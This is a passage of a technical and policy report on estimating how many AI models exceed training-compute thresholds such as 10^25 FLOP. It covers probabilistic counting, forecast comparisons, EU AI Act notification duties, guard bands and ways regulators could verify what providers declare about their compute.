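Counting the central estimates above a compute threshold treats every model as definitely above or definitely below it. On Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6e26 and Mistral Large at 1.1e25 each add one to the count, although Grok-3 is almost certainly above the threshold and Mistral Large's chances are little better than even. A model estimated at 9.9e24 would add nothing, even though its chances would be nearly the same as Mistral Large's.

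### Add up the probabilities

The alternative is to calculate each model's exceedance probability, which is the probability that its true compute is above the threshold, and add the probabilities together. The calculation starts with the distance between the estimate and the threshold, measured in sigmas:

z = (log10(estimate) − log10(threshold)) / sigma

The exceedance probability is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.DIST(z, TRUE). An estimate exactly on the threshold has a z of 0 and a probability of 0.50, however wide its range.

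The table applies this to five entries from the 10^25 list. Epoch AI gives no factor ranges for the list's precision labels, so the ranges used here, ×/÷ 3 for High-precision and ×/÷ 10 for Low-precision, are assumptions.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Assumed 90% range | z | Probability of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | ×/÷ 3 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | ×/÷ 10 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
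| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | ×/÷ 10 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1e25 | ×/÷ 10 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0e25 | ×/÷ 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Expected count | | | | 3.3 |

Five models have central estimates above the threshold, but the expected count is only 3.3. The assumption about the labels has little effect on the expected count. Reading Low-precision as ×/÷ 5 raises it only to 3.5.

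The comparison so far covers only models listed above the threshold, and uncertainty about those can only lower the count. The expected count must also include models listed just below it. Five models estimated at 5e24 FLOP ×/÷ 10 would each have a 0.31 chance of being above 10^25, so together they would add about 1.6 to the expected count and nothing to the ordinary count.

A label's range is a poor substitute for a model's own range when the model is close to the threshold. Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9e24 FLOP. Its chance of exceeding 1e25 FLOP is 0.36 with the label's range of ×/÷ 3, but only 0.02 with the ×/÷ 1.2 range that suits published parameter and token counts.

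Some records have lower and upper bounds. If the bounds enclose 90% of the probability, sigma is log10(upper/lower) / 3.29. DataHub's copy of the database also has yes-or-no fields for "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP". These fields help you find candidates, but they don't show how far a model is from the threshold.

### Put a range on the count

If the errors are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the models, where p is each model's exceedance probability. For the five models this is 0.96, so the standard deviation is about 1. With so few models, it's more informative to work out the chance of each possible count:

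| Number of the five above 10^25 | Independent errors | One error shared by all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 3% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% |

The expected count is 3.3 in both columns. When the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the count usually stays near the middle. When all five models share one error, all five are above the threshold if the estimates are about right or too low, and most fall below it if the estimates are too high.

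Real errors fall between these extremes. Inflection-2.5's estimate, for example, comes partly from GPT-4's. If those two estimates share all their error and the others are independent, the chance that all five models are above the threshold rises from 11% to 16%, and the chance that at most one is above it rises from 3% to 6%.

Monte Carlo simulation is the easiest way to get a range for the count, as long as each round draws every shared error once and applies it to all the models it affects.

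### The 33 models above 10^25

Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in three places: recent releases from leading developers, benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. It reviewed all the recent releases from seven developers with enough hardware for very large training runs (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It checked other developers more briefly. Anthropic isn't among the seven, although five of its models are on the list.

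Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three it believed were above the threshold: GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, it also searched Chinese leaderboards and used a lower cutoff, examining any model that beat those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP. Searching by score is more likely to miss models that used their training compute inefficiently. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data, for example, could score below all three reference models and be missed.

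Epoch AI checked each of the leading image and video services and found three video models that are probably above the threshold, but no image models. It also searched audio, biology and game-playing models and found none above it.

The search found 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI named another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, including the video models Kling and Seedance.

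The same method gives an expected count for all 55. Most of the ten Speculative models have no numeric estimate, and neither do some of the 22, so the last two rows rely on assumed probabilities:

| Group | Models | Assumption | Expected number above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | ×/÷ 3 | 7.3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | ×/÷ 10 | 10.0 |
| Speculative | 10 | 90% chance each | 9.0 |
| Not ruled out | 22 | 30% chance each | 6.6 |
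| Total | 55 | | 32.9 |

The total is almost exactly 33, but it depends on the 30% assumed for the last group. At 10% the total would be 28.5, and at 50% it would be 37.3.

If the errors are independent, the 90% range around 32.9 is about 28 to 38. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors widens it to about 21 to 45. Shared errors don't cancel in a long list the way independent errors largely do, so a small correlation affects a count of 55 models far more than a count of five. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible because seven of the Low-precision estimates come from the same benchmark method.

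The published count was still 33 in November 2026, but the newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from mid-2025. The list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, with a note that Meta was still training it. It leaves out GPT-5, which Epoch AI has since estimated at 6.6e25 FLOP, and Grok 4, which Epoch AI still described in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. The count therefore reflects mid-2025, and the number today is certainly higher.

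### More models sit just below the threshold than just above

Small training runs are more common than large ones, so more models fall just below any high threshold than just above it. Even if estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, errors will therefore move more models above the threshold than below it. Astronomers call this effect Eddington bias. Faint stars outnumber bright ones, so errors in measured brightness make bright stars look more common than they are.

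Suppose 20 models used 5e24 FLOP, 10 used 2e25 FLOP, and every estimate has an independent error of ×/÷ 3. About 15% of the estimates in each group fall on the wrong side of 10^25. On average, 3 models from the first group are wrongly counted as above the threshold and 1.5 from the second are missed, so the count averages 11.5 when the true number is 10.

The size of the bias depends on how quickly models thin out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the number of models likely above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more in May 2025, close to the date of the list of 33 above 10^25. The number therefore fell about tenfold over two orders of magnitude, or threefold for each. If r is the fall per order of magnitude, log-normal errors multiply the count by:

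Inflation = exp((ln(r) × sigma)² / 2)

With r = 3, errors of ×/÷ 3 inflate the count by 5%, errors of ×/÷ 10 by 25%, and errors of ×/÷ 31 by 65%.

Adding up exceedance probabilities doesn't fix this. In the example with 30 models, it makes things worse, giving an average of 12.3. The formula for z assumes that the true value is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, but if smaller models are more common, the true value is more likely to be below. The correction is to lower each estimate before calculating z:

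Corrected log10(estimate) = log10(estimate) − ln(r) × sigma²

With r = 3, this divides a ×/÷ 3 estimate by 1.2 and a ×/÷ 10 estimate by 2.5. The expected count for the five models in the first table falls from 3.3 to 2.3.

That correction is probably too large for these models. It grows with sigma squared, so a label that overstates the uncertainty, as GPT-4's probably does, makes the correction much larger than the evidence justifies. An analyst who has multiplied in a prior from similar models has already made this correction and shouldn't repeat it. But if an estimate is as loose as ×/÷ 10 and the analyst has no prior, omitting the correction is a worse error than making it too large.

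### Missing models

Nobody can assign a probability to a model they have never heard of, and even announced models take a lot of effort to find. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) described an earlier search for models above 10^23 FLOP. They checked leaderboards and model repositories, and ran news searches in 15 languages other than English, reading the top 100 results for each keyword. The searches in Chinese turned up many large models they hadn't known about.

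By April 2024, 81 models had been confirmed above 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 might have been above it but lacked the details needed for an estimate. The total was therefore between 81 and 167. If each of the 86 had an even chance of being above the threshold, the expected total would have been 124, about 50% more than the confirmed count.

A search of the academic literature found no models that the other methods had missed. This is good evidence that the list covered published research well, but not that it covered commercial products as well. Rahman and colleagues give the example of Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, which might have used Salesforce's own model or one from OpenAI. They also warn that developers may train large models without announcing them, and they could not tell how many had.

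The number of chips a developer has limits how many secret models it could have trained, but this limit is only useful at high thresholds. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s perform about 1.7e25 FLOP a day. A developer with that many chips could in principle train about 50 models of 10^25 FLOP every month. At 10^27 FLOP, each run would take all the chips for nearly two months, so the developer couldn't have finished more than about six in a year.

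A dataset's inclusion rules can leave out even more models than secrecy does. Of the at least 324 models that Epoch AI thought were above 10^23 in May 2025, 156 met its criteria for a "notable" model, such as advancing the state of the art or having more than 1,000 citations. Only 84 were notable and also had a specific compute estimate. Counting only those 84 would have understated the total by a factor of almost four. The problem is smaller for the largest models because they nearly always qualify as notable.

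There is no more recent published count of models above 10^23. DataHub's copy from March 2026 lists about 3,600 "entries" for large-scale models, but these can't all be separate models, because the same page gives about 21,600 entries for the whole database, which has fewer than 4,000 models. The entries are probably lines in a file where one record takes up several lines. If large-scale records are as long as the rest, 3,600 lines would be around 600 models, but this is a rough guess.

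### Variants of the same model

Developers often release many versions of one base model, and users make more. Counting every fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 405B as a separate model could add far more to the total than any error in a compute estimate. Epoch AI's list excludes releases built on a model already above the threshold.

Applying this rule requires knowing what each model was built on, which closed developers seldom disclose. For example, the list counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, but the rule would count them as one model if OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o.

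Epoch AI's forecast counts training runs more explicitly. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. A regulator could reasonably count them as two, since R1 has different abilities. Anyone comparing two counts therefore has to check that both treat variants the same way.

Variants also widen the range of the count, because they share the base model's compute and so are nearly always on the same side of the threshold. Ten variants of a model with a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold add five to the expected count, but the number they actually add will nearly always be ten or zero.

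### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Both are 90% ranges.

They start with the total compute used for AI, which grows by a median factor of 4.1 a year in their model. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. A program fills each size band with randomly chosen models until the compute runs out, and repeats the process 1,000 times.

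The 90% ranges cover uncertainty about the growth rate, the split between large and small models, and the share of training compute that goes to the largest run. That share strongly affects the count, because a larger share leaves less compute for other runs of that size. In the paper's simplified example, a 5% share leads to about 56 models in each size band and a 50% share to about five.

The ranges don't cover the choice of assumptions, and some alternatives change the result a lot:

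| Assumption | Median above 10^25 by end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Largest run's share drawn evenly from 5% to 50% | 137 | 88 to 287 |
| Faster historical growth gets more weight | 195 | 115 to 363 |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 132 to 380 |
| Smaller models get much more of the compute | 359 | 205 to 637 |

The last row shows one way to correct for the many smaller models missing from the notable-models dataset. Its median is above the top of the baseline range. Kumar and Manning say their ranges don't account for this selection effect. They also give results for a milder correction, but every number matches the row for 70–90% training compute, which looks like a copying error.

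The ranges also leave out error in the underlying compute estimates, because the model uses Epoch AI's recorded figures as exact. This omission matters less than the others. If every recorded figure were twice the true value, the number of models actually above 10^25 would be the number recorded above 2 × 10^25. Interpolating between the forecasts for 10^25 and 10^26 puts that number at about 133, which is well inside the range around the original forecast of 165.

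Kumar and Manning used their model to reproduce the counts above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 for each year from 2020 to 2023, and all 12 fell within its 90% ranges. This is only limited support for the model, because they had fitted it to data from those same years, and in four of the 12 cases both the true count and the whole predicted range were zero. The result for 2024 is a better test because they didn't use that year's data for the fit, although they did set the size of the year's largest AI model to match the database. Their model gave a count of 23 above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24.

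### Epoch AI's forecast

A month later, Epoch AI published its own forecast of the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware price-performance and training time. It then projected how many notable models will appear each year and how many will be within a factor of ten of the largest. It drew their sizes from the distribution seen since 2010.

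The forecast's conservative, median and aggressive scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80 models by the start of 2027, and 61, 235 and 528 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. The median scenario continues past trends, and the aggressive one assumes an investment boom spread over many developers.

The 80% band around each scenario covers uncertainty in hardware price-performance, training time and the distribution of compute across models, but not in the three inputs that define the scenarios: investment, the total number of models and the number near the largest run. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the differences between scenarios. Epoch AI doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the numbers 10 and 80 are not the ends of an 80% or 90% range.

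Random errors in past compute estimates widen the historical distribution that the forecast draws from. The forecast has no separate input for estimation errors either, so it treats the extra spread as real differences between models.

Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method by predicting the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models with data up to 2022 and 8.5 with data up to 2019. The simplified version extended the trend in training compute directly, so the test did not check the investment projections.

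### How the forecasts have fared

The two forecasts overlap for models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median scenario (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

The forecasts are fairly close, but both rely on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, so they would share any error in it.

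At least four models released by the end of 2025 have published estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and, on Epoch AI's revised figure, GPT-4.5. Four is within Kumar and Manning's range and below Epoch AI's median. For 10^25, Kumar and Manning predicted 45 models by the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 64. Adding GPT-5 and Grok 4 to the list of 33 gives 35. Both counts are minimums because nobody has published a full count since mid-2025, so they can't show that either forecast was too high.

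The size of the largest run is a more worrying sign for the forecasts. Epoch AI's median scenario has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3 in February 2025, which implies a run of about 5e27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times the size of Grok 4. Developers may have trained a model that large without disclosing it, or they may have chosen not to train one. Transformer reports that developers were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long pre-training runs, and that Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals despite its record amount of pre-training data. Kumar and Manning's range for models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026 is 0 to 5, so even a true count of zero wouldn't contradict their forecast.

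Chip sales give a rough check on the inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth would require the share of that computing power used for AI workloads to rise about 1.6-fold every year, which can't go on for long. This suggests their median for 2028 may be too high, although the models missing from the dataset bias it downward.

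### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Fixed thresholds capture more models every year. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold of one-tenth the compute of the largest model so far. With that threshold, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges that run from 6 to 35.

A moving threshold is harder to apply to uncertain estimates because the threshold is itself an estimate. If Grok 4 is the largest model at 5e26 FLOP, the threshold is 5e25 FLOP. A model estimated at 1e26 FLOP ×/÷ 3 has an 85% chance of exceeding the threshold if Grok 4's compute is known exactly, but only a 77% chance if Grok 4's compute is also uncertain by ×/÷ 3 and the errors are independent.

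An error in the largest model's estimate can also move many other models across the threshold at once. If Grok 4 really used 1e27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 1e26, and GPT-5, at 6.6e25, and Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2e25, would drop below it. An error in the other direction would matter less. If Grok 4 used only 2.5e26 FLOP, the threshold would fall only to 4.6e25, because Grok-3, at 4.6e26 on Epoch AI's list, would then be the largest model.

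## Decide whether a model is legally over a threshold

An outsider's estimate can start a legal inquiry, but the EU AI Act requires the provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute and notify the European Commission if the total is above 10^25 FLOP. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It knows its own chips, utilisation and token counts, so the Commission expects its estimate to be much more accurate than an outsider's could be.

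### The 30% margin

The accuracy standard comes from the same European Commission guidelines that explain cumulative compute. They don't bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Neither the standard nor the threshold seems to have changed by December 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. The amendments also added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement tools, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so anyone relying on the number should check for one.

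The European Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. When it notifies the Commission, it gives the compute to two significant figures and explains any approximations.

Since the margin is 30% of the reported figure, the true value can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that figure:

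| Reported compute (FLOP) | True compute allowed by the margin | Could the true value be on the other side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6e24 | 5.3e24 to 9.9e24 | No |
| 7.7e24 | 5.4e24 to 1.001e25 | Yes, just |
| 9.5e24 | 6.7e24 to 1.2e25 | Yes |
| 1.4e25 | 9.8e24 to 1.8e25 | Yes, just |
| 1.5e25 | 1.1e25 to 2.0e25 | No |

The error margin doesn't change the threshold. A provider that estimates 1.1e25 FLOP has to notify, even though the true figure could be 7.7e24. A provider that estimates 9.5e24 only has to keep monitoring its compute.

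That second case is less clear because, under the guidelines, a provider may also have to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The guidelines don't define this phrase as a probability or give a confidence level for the 30% margin. If the margin is a 90% range, a model reported at 9.5e24 has about a 40% chance of being above 10^25. Whether 40% is "reasonably likely" is a question for lawyers, and a cautious provider would ask the Commission.

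Being free to choose a method matters when two methods give different results. Suppose a provider estimates 1.3e25 FLOP from its hardware and 9.0e24 from parameters and tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, about the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods. If the true figure is 1.1e25, both estimates are within the 30% margin, but only the hardware estimate leads to a notification.

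Erben and colleagues would close this gap by requiring both methods and taking the harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the two estimates. Here it gives 1.06e25, so the provider would have to notify. But the harmonic mean can never be more than twice the smaller estimate, so it is a strange choice for guarding against under-reporting. If the provider understated its parameter-token estimate as 3e24, the harmonic mean would fall to 4.9e24, while the midpoint on the log scale would be 6.2e24. Both averages would be below the threshold, so a regulator needs to see both original estimates.

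The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. One of its worked examples, an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, comes to 1.08e23 FLOP at the assumed utilisation of 50%, but only 8.6e22 at 40%. An error in the estimate usually matters less here, because the 10^23 criterion is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it used less than 10^23.

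### When to notify

The provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may therefore have to notify before training ends or even starts. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, because they have to plan and allocate the chips by then.

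Erben and colleagues looked at what a developer knows at each stage before training. Three to twelve months ahead, while it is still planning its infrastructure, the developer has only a rough idea of the model's size. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable. In the last two weeks, the developer commits its chips to a final configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at that point, when the estimate is good but most of the compute is still unused.

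They would also have the provider submit its cluster specifications, expected utilisation, and minimum and maximum training times. The two times are especially useful because they show whether a longer run would cross the threshold even if the planned one wouldn't.

Suppose a developer plans to use 10,000 H100s for 25 days at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 25 × 86,400 × 4e14 = 8.6e24 FLOP

The developer has nothing to notify yet. If it later decides to add reinforcement learning worth 20% of the pre-training compute, the total becomes 1.04e25 FLOP, and the two weeks start when it knows the total will cross the threshold. Four more days of pre-training would have about the same effect. The European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep counting compute after release.

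This gets harder if developers move to continuous training, where they keep updating a model and never commit to one large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty could then start when a developer commits to a training plan it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### What an outside estimate can show

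The guidelines don't specify how probable it must be that a model is above the threshold before the Commission can act on an outside estimate. If the standard were 95%, the low end of the estimate's 90% range would have to be at or above the threshold, because 5% of the probability lies below that range. If the 90% range is ×/÷ k, the central value would have to be at least k times the threshold.

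The table gives the central value needed for three levels of probability:

| 90% range | Typical case | 75% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×/÷ 1.2 | Published parameters and tokens | 1.1e25 | 1.2e25 | 1.3e25 |
| ×/÷ 3 | Confident label | 1.6e25 | 3.0e25 | 4.7e25 |
| ×/÷ 5 | Benchmark estimate | 1.9e25 | 5.0e25 | 9.7e25 |
| ×/÷ 10 | Likely label | 2.6e25 | 1.0e26 | 2.6e26 |
| ×/÷ 31 | Speculative label | 4.1e25 | 3.1e26 | 1.3e27 |

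For the US threshold of 10^26, every value is ten times higher.

At the 10^25 FLOP threshold, Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25, rated Confident) and Grok-3 (3.5e26, rated Likely) pass the 95% test. GPT-4 (2.1e25) would pass only if its range were ×/÷ 2.1 or narrower, which would mean trusting the SemiAnalysis leak. GPT-5 (6.6e25, rated Speculative) fails because it has only an 82% chance of being above the threshold, even though its central estimate is more than six times the threshold. At 10^26, Grok 4 (about 5e26) passes only if its estimate is accurate to within ×/÷ 5.

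These values assume that the estimator has already allowed for small models being more common than large ones. Without that correction, a Likely estimate would need a central value of about 2.5e26 instead of 1.0e26.

Conversely, showing that a model is below the threshold requires a central value of at most 10^25 divided by k, so a Likely estimate would have to be 1e24 or lower. This is also harder because outsiders can rarely see all the compute that counts under the law. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B is almost certainly below 10^25 on its published parameter and token counts, which give 7.9e24 FLOP. If Alibaba had also used 2.1e24 FLOP, or 27% more, to generate private synthetic data, the cumulative total would reach the threshold.

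An estimate that leaves out some of the compute is therefore still good evidence that a model is above the threshold, but poor evidence that it is below.

### Guard bands and shared risk

Measurement scientists have rules for deciding whether something exceeds a limit when the measurement is uncertain. The international guide is JCGM 106, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012). It separates the legal limit from the cut-off that an inspector applies to the measured value. The distance between them is called a guard band.

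With no guard band, the inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both sides bear some risk of a wrong decision. For a measurement exactly on the limit, the chance of an error is about 50% whichever way the inspector decides. People who use this rule usually also cap the measurement's uncertainty, since otherwise the risk could be large even far from the limit.

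The Commission's rule for providers is close to simple acceptance. The provider compares its best estimate with 10^25, and the 30% margin limits how uncertain that estimate can be.

A guard band makes one kind of wrong decision less likely and the other more likely. One example in JCGM 106 is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke it, they should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. This guard band protects drivers from being ticketed wrongly. An inspector who wanted to protect the public from a contaminant would instead put the cut-off below the legal limit, and so reject some samples that are probably acceptable.

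For training compute, the guard band is a multiplier. The 95% column in the table above amounts to a guard band of ×3 for a Confident estimate and ×10 for a Likely one. Such a rule protects providers, but it would miss many models that are above the threshold. If a model's true compute is 3e25 FLOP and an outsider estimates it with an error of ×/÷ 10, the estimate will reach 1e26 only about one time in five.

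The right guard band depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wrongly including a model makes its provider carry out evaluations, report incidents and meet security requirements that the law doesn't demand. Wrongly missing one means that nobody has to do these things for a model that may be dangerous. If the aim is to keep the expected cost as low as possible, a regulator should act when:

Probability of exceeding the threshold > cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly not acting)

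The cost of wrongly acting depends on the action. Asking a company for a document is cheap, while fining it for a duty it never had is a serious injustice. The cost ratios below are invented, but they show how much the cut-off can move:

| Action | Cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly not acting | Probability needed | Central value for ×/÷ 3 | Central value for ×/÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
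| Request information | One-ninth | 10% | 4.2e24 | 1.7e24 |
| Evaluate the model | Equal | 50% | 1.0e25 | 1.0e25 |
| Fine the provider for not notifying | 19 times | 95% | 3.0e25 | 1.0e26 |

When the range is wider, the regulator requests information at a lower central estimate and imposes a penalty only at a higher one. Under these assumptions, an estimate of 2e24 ×/÷ 10 would justify an information request, but 2e24 ×/÷ 3 would not.

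The formula counts every missed model as an equally serious mistake, which isn't realistic. A model at 1.1e25 FLOP is probably no more dangerous than one at 9e24, so mistakes close to the threshold do little harm. Missing a model at 1e26 is much worse. A rough estimate of 1e25 ×/÷ 10 leaves a 5% chance that the model used more than 1e26 FLOP, which may be a better reason to investigate than the 50% chance that it is over the threshold.

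### What the Commission can do with an estimate

Outside estimates can reach the Commission in several ways. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model that may pose systemic risk. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies that build products on a model can file a reasoned complaint. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report the real chip count, and that could be more useful than many outside estimates.

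The obvious next step is for the Commission to request information from the provider. Providers of general-purpose models, other than some open-source models, must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. If the Commission gets this documentation, it can replace an outside estimate that has a range of ×/÷ 10 with one that should be within 30%.

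If the answer isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce the risks or withdraw the model from the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

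The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and it doesn't always need to know the compute to do this. The European Commission describes two routes:

| | Provider failed to notify | Model has equivalent capabilities or impact |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to establish | The model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | The model is comparable to the most advanced ones, using a list of criteria |
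| When the duties start | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
| Fine for not notifying | Possible | Not applicable |

A compute estimate matters most when the Commission claims that a provider failed to notify it, because the date the model crossed 10^25 FLOP determines how long the provider has been breaking the rules. If the evidence on compute is weak, the Commission can rely on the model's capabilities instead and drop that claim. The listed criteria also include compute, and they allow the Commission to use estimates of it.

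A provider can contest the result by arguing in its notification that the model, though above 10^25 FLOP, doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.2e25 has a better case than one at 1e26. The most advanced models also keep improving, and by 2026 the largest known training run was about 50 times the threshold. A provider just above the threshold may therefore do better to argue about capabilities than about a 20% error in its compute estimate.

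A provider can't use its safety measures as an argument, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. After a designation based on capabilities or impact, the provider has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and has to give new reasons.

The Commission first used its powers to request information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. Some questions concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

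None of these reports describes a designation or dispute in which an estimate of training compute mattered. One could have happened without becoming public, because the Commission keeps the information it collects confidential and a provider has little reason to publicise an argument about its compute. But no public precedent yet shows how much weight an outside estimate would get.

### Check what providers declare

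The system depends heavily on providers telling the truth. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build its own capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute.

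Erben and colleagues propose comparing estimates made by different methods, a check that takes fairly little effort. The provider would report a hardware-time estimate and a parameter-token estimate, and the regulator could add its own, perhaps based on energy use. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but acknowledge that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

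A factor of ten is far too loose for models near the threshold. A provider could declare 9e24 FLOP while the regulator estimated 8e25, and the gap would still be acceptable. The Commission's accuracy standard implies a much tighter limit, because if two estimates are both within 30% of the true value, the larger can be at most 1.3 / 0.7 = 1.86 times the smaller. If a provider's own figures differ by more than that, at least one is outside the margin.

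The regulator's own estimate will be less precise, so the limit on the gap between it and the provider's estimate should be wider. If the regulator's range is ×/÷ 3 and the provider's margin is a 90% range, a gap of 2 combined standard deviations is a factor of 4. A larger gap would be a good reason to ask for the underlying records.

Such a check could use energy consumption. At 40% utilisation and 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 8e24 FLOP takes about 7.2 gigawatt-hours. If a provider declares 8e24 FLOP but its documentation gives 18 gigawatt-hours for training, that energy would be enough for 2e25 FLOP on the same assumptions. This doesn't prove that the provider under-reported its compute, because it may have had poor utilisation or included its experiments in the energy figure. A provider that has kept proper records can easily show which explanation is right.

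Erben and colleagues admit that comparing methods can't detect fraud, because most inputs come from the provider. A provider that trained a model with 1.6e25 FLOP could report half its actual token count and half its actual chip-hours. Both estimates would then be 8e24 FLOP, and the implied utilisation would look normal. To pass the energy check as well, the provider would only have to halve the energy figure it reports.

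Cloud companies could supply more independent evidence, since they already record their customers' chip use for billing. But these records mostly give an upper limit on a model's training compute. Suppose a developer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for about 4.1e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and declared a model of 9e24. The declared run would account for 22% of the total, which is plausible because developers often spend most of their compute on experiments.

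There are practical problems too. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, and a developer who wanted to hide a run could split it among several clouds. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for records to support their declaration. This would help honest developers near the threshold but wouldn't catch dishonest ones.

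A provider might also fail to declare a model, leaving the regulator with no figures to compare. The regulator then first has to find out who could have trained one. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to very large amounts of compute, much as banks have to identify their customers. Outside estimates are sometimes the only sign that an undeclared model may be over the threshold.

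### The US thresholds

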